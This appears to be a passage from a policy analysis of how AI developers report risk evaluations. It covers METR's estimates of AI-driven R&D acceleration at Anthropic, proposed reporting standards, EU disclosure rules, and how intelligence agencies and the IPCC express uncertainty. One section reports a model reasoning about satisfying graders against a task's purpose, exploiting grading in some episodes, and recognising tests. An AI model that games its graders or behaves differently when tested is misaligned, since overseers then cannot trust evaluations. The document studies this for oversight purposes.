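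The two versions are consistent. If the best estimate is just under two, "not yet" is the more likely answer. But an estimate of 1.97 with a standard error of 0.2, for example, would leave a 44% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would reduce that chance, though evidently not enough for the company to dismiss the possibility.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but doubts the company's judgement about the threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

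#### What each figure measures

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the following months. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

The 1.9 figure is a rate of improvement across a series of models, so it can't describe any single one. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. In his review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz attaches the 1.9 to Model 4 and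 identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Adding newer models does change the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says this is why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Figure | What it measures | Models or period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Growth of index scores, from the Haiku 5.5 card | Without the newest unreleased models |
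| 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Acceleration of progress, from the Mythos 5.2 card | Claude models including Mythos 5.2 |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth of index scores, from METR | Claude models including Models 2, 3 and 4 |
| About 2 (possibly 1.3 or 3) | METR's overall judgement of the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| About 12 | Employees' own estimates of their productivity | The most capable internal model in October |

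The ranges for 1.88 and 1.9 are 95% confidence intervals, which cover only statistical uncertainty. The range of 1.3 to 3 reflects METR's broader doubts. It is a judgement about how far off the estimate could be without surprising the assessors.

The figure of 12 measures something different. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Ten hours of work would then take about five hours and 25 minutes, so the researcher would be only about 1.8 times as fast overall. The company may speed up even less if researchers have to wait for computing power.

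METR's staff also disagree with each other. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, but he noted that others at METR disagreed. In the November assessment, METR attributes the estimate of a doubled pace to most of the project's staff and acknowledges considerable disagreement within the team. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work. She thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already.

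#### Disagreements about facts

Anthropic and METR barely disagree about the pace, since their figures of 1.88 and 1.9 are nearly the same. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

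The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little basis for a different estimate.

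The index also may not represent progress in general, because it concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check. AI may be improving more slowly at research that requires taste or long-term judgement, so METR warns that the index could overstate the acceleration. But METR also found that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

#### Disagreements about the definition

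The remaining disagreements would persist even if everyone accepted the same measurements. In the Mythos 5.2 card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic says internal use of the model does not accelerate its overall research progress "by a factor of 2". This is a claim about the effect of AI alone. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, so METR's figures support Anthropic's statement on that reading.

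But under Anthropic's policy, AI only has to be a substantial cause of the doubling, and a share of 80% would easily count. The verdict then depends on the standard of proof, just as it did for the 1.88 estimate.

The result also depends on the baseline. The policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, whereas METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledges that growth in the company's early years may have been unusually slow. If the correct baseline were 20% faster than METR's, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

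Anthropic based the threshold crossing it reported in its share-sale filing partly on future models, and did not count Mythos 5.2 itself. The policy's requirements for outside review and possible delay apply to models that cross the threshold, so if only future models count, Anthropic can release Mythos 5.2 without meeting them.

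## What a report must show for its verdict to be checked

An outsider can check a verdict only by repeating the steps from the evidence to the conclusion and seeing which choices affected the answer. Scores alone don't allow this. In the earlier Bayesian example, the same four results led to opposite decisions, depending on whether the assessors treated the tests as independent. Without knowing which assumption the assessors made, a reader couldn't tell whether the verdict followed from the results.

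An outsider first needs the threshold and the cut-off for each test, with some proof that the developer set them before seeing the scores. They also need every result, including those that count against the verdict. Suppose a model's score on a test averages 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5 between runs. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score will report about 54 on average, and readers can't tell from that score that four higher ones were left out.

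A low score also means little unless the reader knows how hard the assessors tried to raise it. To follow the rest of the argument, the reader needs to know how much weight the assessors gave each result, or why they trusted one over another, and what they assumed in the scenario, such as how skilled the attacker is. The developer should say who disagreed and why, how confident it is, and which results would have reversed its verdict.

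### Three proposals compared

Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card, a short form on which testers explain what a test's score is supposed to mean. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests. After consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

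| What an outsider needs | Jo and Wilson | Barnett and Thiergart | McCaslin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs set beforehand | No | Only as "red lines" that a regulator might set | Yes, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| All results | Results under other definitions of capability | No | Results under other test conditions, but no list of every test |
| Elicitation effort | Which settings varied and which stayed fixed | An argument that the effort was adequate | Prompts, tools, number of attempts and efforts to bypass safeguards |
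| Weights or reasons | What a higher score means and which skills each task needs | No | How much each test contributed to the verdict |
| Scenario assumptions | No | Yes, in the most detail | The attacker, the route and the ability tested |
| Dissent | No | Outside review only | Yes, and how the developer dealt with it |
| Confidence | Sources of variation in the scores | Whether each assumption is justified | Margins of error, and notable uncertainties about the verdict |
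| What would have changed the verdict | No | The failure of a listed assumption | Yes, and whether the developer registered it beforehand |

The Evaluation Card is the narrowest of the three, but it covers the choice of how to define capability, which the others largely take for granted. Jo and Wilson analysed the answers of seven open models under four definitions. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning rose markedly when the analysis allowed for wrong answers caused by a lack of world knowledge. In a weapons test, wrong answers about a photograph of a failed experiment might similarly reflect poor laboratory knowledge or poor vision. The card therefore includes a robustness check, in which the assessors repeat the analysis under another plausible definition and explain any difference.

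Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it did badly on tests. These are that the assessors considered every relevant route to harm, that a model that fails the test tasks is also unable to do the dangerous ones, and that the elicitation was good enough. A developer that uses the same tests to predict its next model's capabilities must make seven more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear well before the danger does.

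They think a developer might be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, since assessors only have to find the routes that human attackers could find. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might use a route no human has thought of. Under their proposal, regulators would halt development when a developer couldn't justify its assumptions. By their own account, many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so the rule could stop much of frontier development. A regulator could still require developers to disclose their assumptions without adopting the halt. If a developer writes that attackers can't avoid a certain laboratory step by buying what they need, a biologist who knows of a supplier can object.

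STREAM is the most complete. A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. Everything must appear in one document, so a link to the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. The score measures only reporting. As with the ratings of safety frameworks described earlier, a developer could score well with poor tests if it described them fully enough for others to see that they were poor.

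None of the three proposals fully solves the problem of missing results. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that when a criterion applies only in some circumstances, outsiders often can't tell that a developer should have met it. Outsiders also often can't tell when a developer ran a test and never mentioned it. The developer could address this by giving an outside body a list of planned tests before starting, and later explaining any missing from the results.

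### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), written by three of STREAM's creators, applies STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of the time. The paper counts how many criteria each company met at least partly for each test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

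Of the 23 criteria in the combined comparison, 16 were partly met by at least one company, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying one another. For example, Google was the only one of the three companies to give margins of error for its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two reported. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's chart of six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the others. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how close it was to expert level.

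A seemingly small detail, the test's answer format, affected how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model picks one correct answer. Both models scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no improvement in virology. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report.

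Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. No company gave an example question, full details of its elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have reversed its conclusion. Anthropic published cut-offs for individual tests but didn't explain how results above them would combine to change its verdict. OpenAI had internal "indicative thresholds" for the same purpose. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish a set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk, while remaining free to change their interpretation later. Publishing such a set would answer the earlier question of what would have reversed the verdict on Mythos 5.2.

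The study covers only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, and its authors think reporting has become more detailed over time. They were also grading companies against a standard they had written themselves. To limit bias, two of them usually scored each test independently, and they sent the results to the companies for comment.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found similar gaps in ordinary benchmark results. Its public database, which is separate from Jo and Wilson's similarly named form, covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the reported results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same result, outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and developers gave none.

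For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no published check on it. When several organisations had tested the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the study's 5% limit about half the time. A single published score therefore establishes little, even when nobody has a reason to keep the method secret. Most of these benchmarks have nothing to do with weapons, and their results rarely decide whether a company adds safeguards.

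### What the EU requires

European Union law backs some of this disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that they may also comply in other ways, and that from August 2026 the European Commission can demand information or order a recall. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that signatories analyse each systemic risk using tests, models of the risk and other information, and must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they release the AI model.

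A signatory sets out this reasoning in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. It must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, describe its margin of safety, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also explains its assumptions about how people will use the model, how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The Model Report includes any reports by independent evaluators.

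The signatory also provides at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random choice prevents a company from showing only its most reassuring examples. But if a model did something dangerous in 10% of runs, five random samples would miss it 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The code therefore covers most of what an outsider needs to check the verdict, including what would change it, but the full report goes to the AI Office. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code also does not specifically require a company to report disagreement among its own assessors.

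### How METR reviews a company's argument

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR gave each main claim three separate ratings instead of a single grade. It rated adequacy of information (whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly), analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supported the claim) and METR's agreement with the claim. Its ratings for three of the claims about Claude Opus 4.6 were as follows.

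| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't fully automate research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The last row records that METR accepted a conclusion but not the argument for it. METR relied on outside evidence instead of Anthropic's staff survey. If METR had published only "agree", Anthropic would have had less reason to improve the survey.

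METR's scale can understate the flaws in a bad argument for a true conclusion, because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it leads METR to disagree significantly with the key conclusion. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and might then have rated some issues critical. The rating for rigour therefore depended partly on facts that weren't in Anthropic's argument. If reviewers rated the argument as if they knew nothing else, they could judge how well it supports its conclusion separately from whether the conclusion is true.

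#### Access and independence

METR saw material that the public didn't. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, some results from internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and an internal review of the Risk Report. From an earlier review, METR also had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from a published report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The review is more credible because METR could compare Anthropic's summaries with some of the underlying material. METR found the summaries of the survey and the monitoring generally consistent with what it had seen, except for the inaccurate sentence, described earlier, about the survey.

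Anthropic chose much of the material METR received, and METR didn't assess whether withholding that material from the public was justified. METR also didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement doesn't cover them.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic made no redactions, but during this pilot it could also veto publication. A veto makes a set of published reviews less informative, even if every review is honest. If five of ten commissioned reviews are unfavourable and the company blocks four of those, readers will see five favourable reviews and one unfavourable one. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to get it published.

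This concern is smaller here because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was carrying out the review, and because the published review was critical. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, readers could have noticed that the review was missing, although they wouldn't have known why. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them. The team that Anthropic later admitted to its offices, described at the start, works on roughly those terms.

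### Flattering comparisons and overconfident verdicts

Google published 217 pages on the safety and security of Gemini 4 Argon, along with a 14-page model card. Mowshowitz welcomed the length, but complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. Google wrote, for instance, that the results of attempts to make the model misbehave "satisfied required launch thresholds", which is little use to a reader who doesn't know the thresholds.

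He also accuses Google of choosing its comparisons so that Argon always wins. He says Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, most obviously on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Google could have had an innocent reason for switching, such as an older model never having taken a newer test. A table showing all three models on every measure would let readers judge the accusation.

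Choosing a different earlier model for comparison on each measure can make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose a new model is no better than two earlier ones, and luck decides how the three rank on each of 12 measures. The new model will beat any one earlier model on about six measures, but it will beat at least one of the two on about eight. If the developer reports only those wins and leaves out the other four measures, the new model will win every reported comparison. A developer can avoid suspicion by naming the comparison models before testing and using all of them on every measure.

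Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a lot of unfavorable evidence but states some conclusions more firmly than that evidence allows. Anthropic didn't write a new Risk Report for the model because, it said, Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier of capability beyond Claude Mythos Preview. Yet Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to weapons. Anthropic gave reasons for discounting both results, and Opus 4.8 was weaker overall. However, a model that is weaker overall can still be the most capable at one dangerous step, so the overall comparison doesn't establish that an older assessment covers every risk.

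Anthropic also rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Part of the evidence was the model's written reasoning during training. In about 0.1% of training episodes, it included speculation about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A preliminary analysis of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs that it exploited this in about 0.5%. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring written reasoning alone may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute also found that the model, when asked, could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

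None of this shows that Opus 4.8 was dangerous, and the 0.5% includes cases Anthropic considered harmless. But test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model can recognise tests, and readers can't tell from "very low" how much weaker. Anthropic could have kept the estimate and added that its confidence in it was limited. Readers can make this criticism only because Anthropic published the figures, and a company that left them out would have looked more certain and received less criticism.

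### How intelligence agencies and climate scientists report doubt

American intelligence analysts separate an estimate from their confidence in it. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards, defines words for likelihood as probability ranges, with "very unlikely" meaning 5–20% and "likely" meaning 55–80%. Confidence is a separate judgement about how good the evidence and reasoning are. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Under the directive, analysts should also explain their assumptions and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their view.

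The US intelligence agencies' 2021 assessment of the origins of COVID-19 reported where the agencies disagreed and how confident they were. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that natural exposure to an infected animal was the most likely cause. Another agency thought, with moderate confidence, that a laboratory incident was most likely, and analysts at three more couldn't settle on either explanation. A verdict of "natural origin, by majority" would have hidden the disagreement and the majority's low confidence.

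Dissents can still disappear when officials prepare a public version. In the classified estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau explained why it didn't accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In the paper published that month, officials wrote only that "most analysts" thought Iraq was doing so. Readers could infer that some analysts disagreed, but not who or why. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, described in the previous section, differed in a similar way.

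The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates evidence and agreement separately. Evidence can be limited, medium or robust, and agreement low, medium or high. The IPCC uses both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. When it can quantify a finding, it adds a likelihood such as "very likely", which means at least 90%.

These scales would have described the staff survey on Opus 4.6 better than Anthropic's sentence did. Agreement was high after the follow-up conversations, but the evidence was limited because it came from 16 colleagues answering a coarse question. If two good laboratory trials disagreed, the evidence would be robust but agreement would be low. A developer should respond to limited evidence by collecting more, and to low agreement by finding out why the results or experts differ.

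AI developers could easily adopt the separate scales, the signed dissents and the list of developments that would change the verdict, but they would need to change the likelihood scales. The lowest band is 1–5% in Directive 203 ("almost no chance") and 0–1% in the IPCC's scale ("exceptionally unlikely"), so either term could describe a risk of catastrophe that few people would accept. Developers would need bands that extend to one in 10,000 or below, and for many threats they lack the evidence to choose between such bands.

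Dissent is also harder to obtain within a company, where an employee who disagrees with a release may work for the person who approved it. An intelligence agency that disagrees has its own analysts, budget and director. Anonymous answers would help, as would printing outside evaluators' views next to the company's own. Many of a developer's results also come from a single team, unlike the research the IPCC draws on, which many independent groups have published.

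### What developers can't publish, and what they can do instead

Some details are dangerous to publish. Readers may learn what to try from a question that tests whether a model can improve a pathogen, and a full account of how assessors got past the safeguards would help attackers do the same. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, except any that would alert malicious people to a new way to cause harm. Redaction often solves the problem. A developer can remove the pathogen's name and the key steps from an example question and still show whether the model had to recall a fact or plan an experiment. Reed and colleagues point out that even a redacted example would have helped readers of the Claude Opus 4 report, who couldn't tell which kind of question its private 33-question bioweapons test contained.

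Leaked test questions pose a different problem, because a later model may learn the answers. Publishing one example from a large test barely affects later scores, since a model that memorised it would gain at most one correct answer. When a developer retires a saturated test, it can publish more of the questions, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

A claim of trade secrecy is harder for an outsider to assess. Google kept its description of Argon's safeguards vague for this reason, according to Mowshowitz. Detailed elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable. But a company can make the same claim to hide a weak method, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out paragraph whether it has done so.

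For all three kinds of secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the missing details to an independent body, which then provides a statement for the report. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no points for the omission. The statement needs to be specific, because a reader learns much more from "the assessors used the strongest methods we know of, and we tried two others without raising the score" than from "we reviewed the elicitation". The body should also say whether the redactions were justified and whether any hidden material weakens the published conclusion.

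The developer could give the same body its cut-offs and list of planned tests before the assessment. The body could then confirm that neither had changed, without revealing dangerous questions to anyone else. It would need the expertise to judge the material and the freedom to report problems. McCaslin and colleagues suggest government AI institutes, but the British and American ones face the limits on access and publication described at the start.
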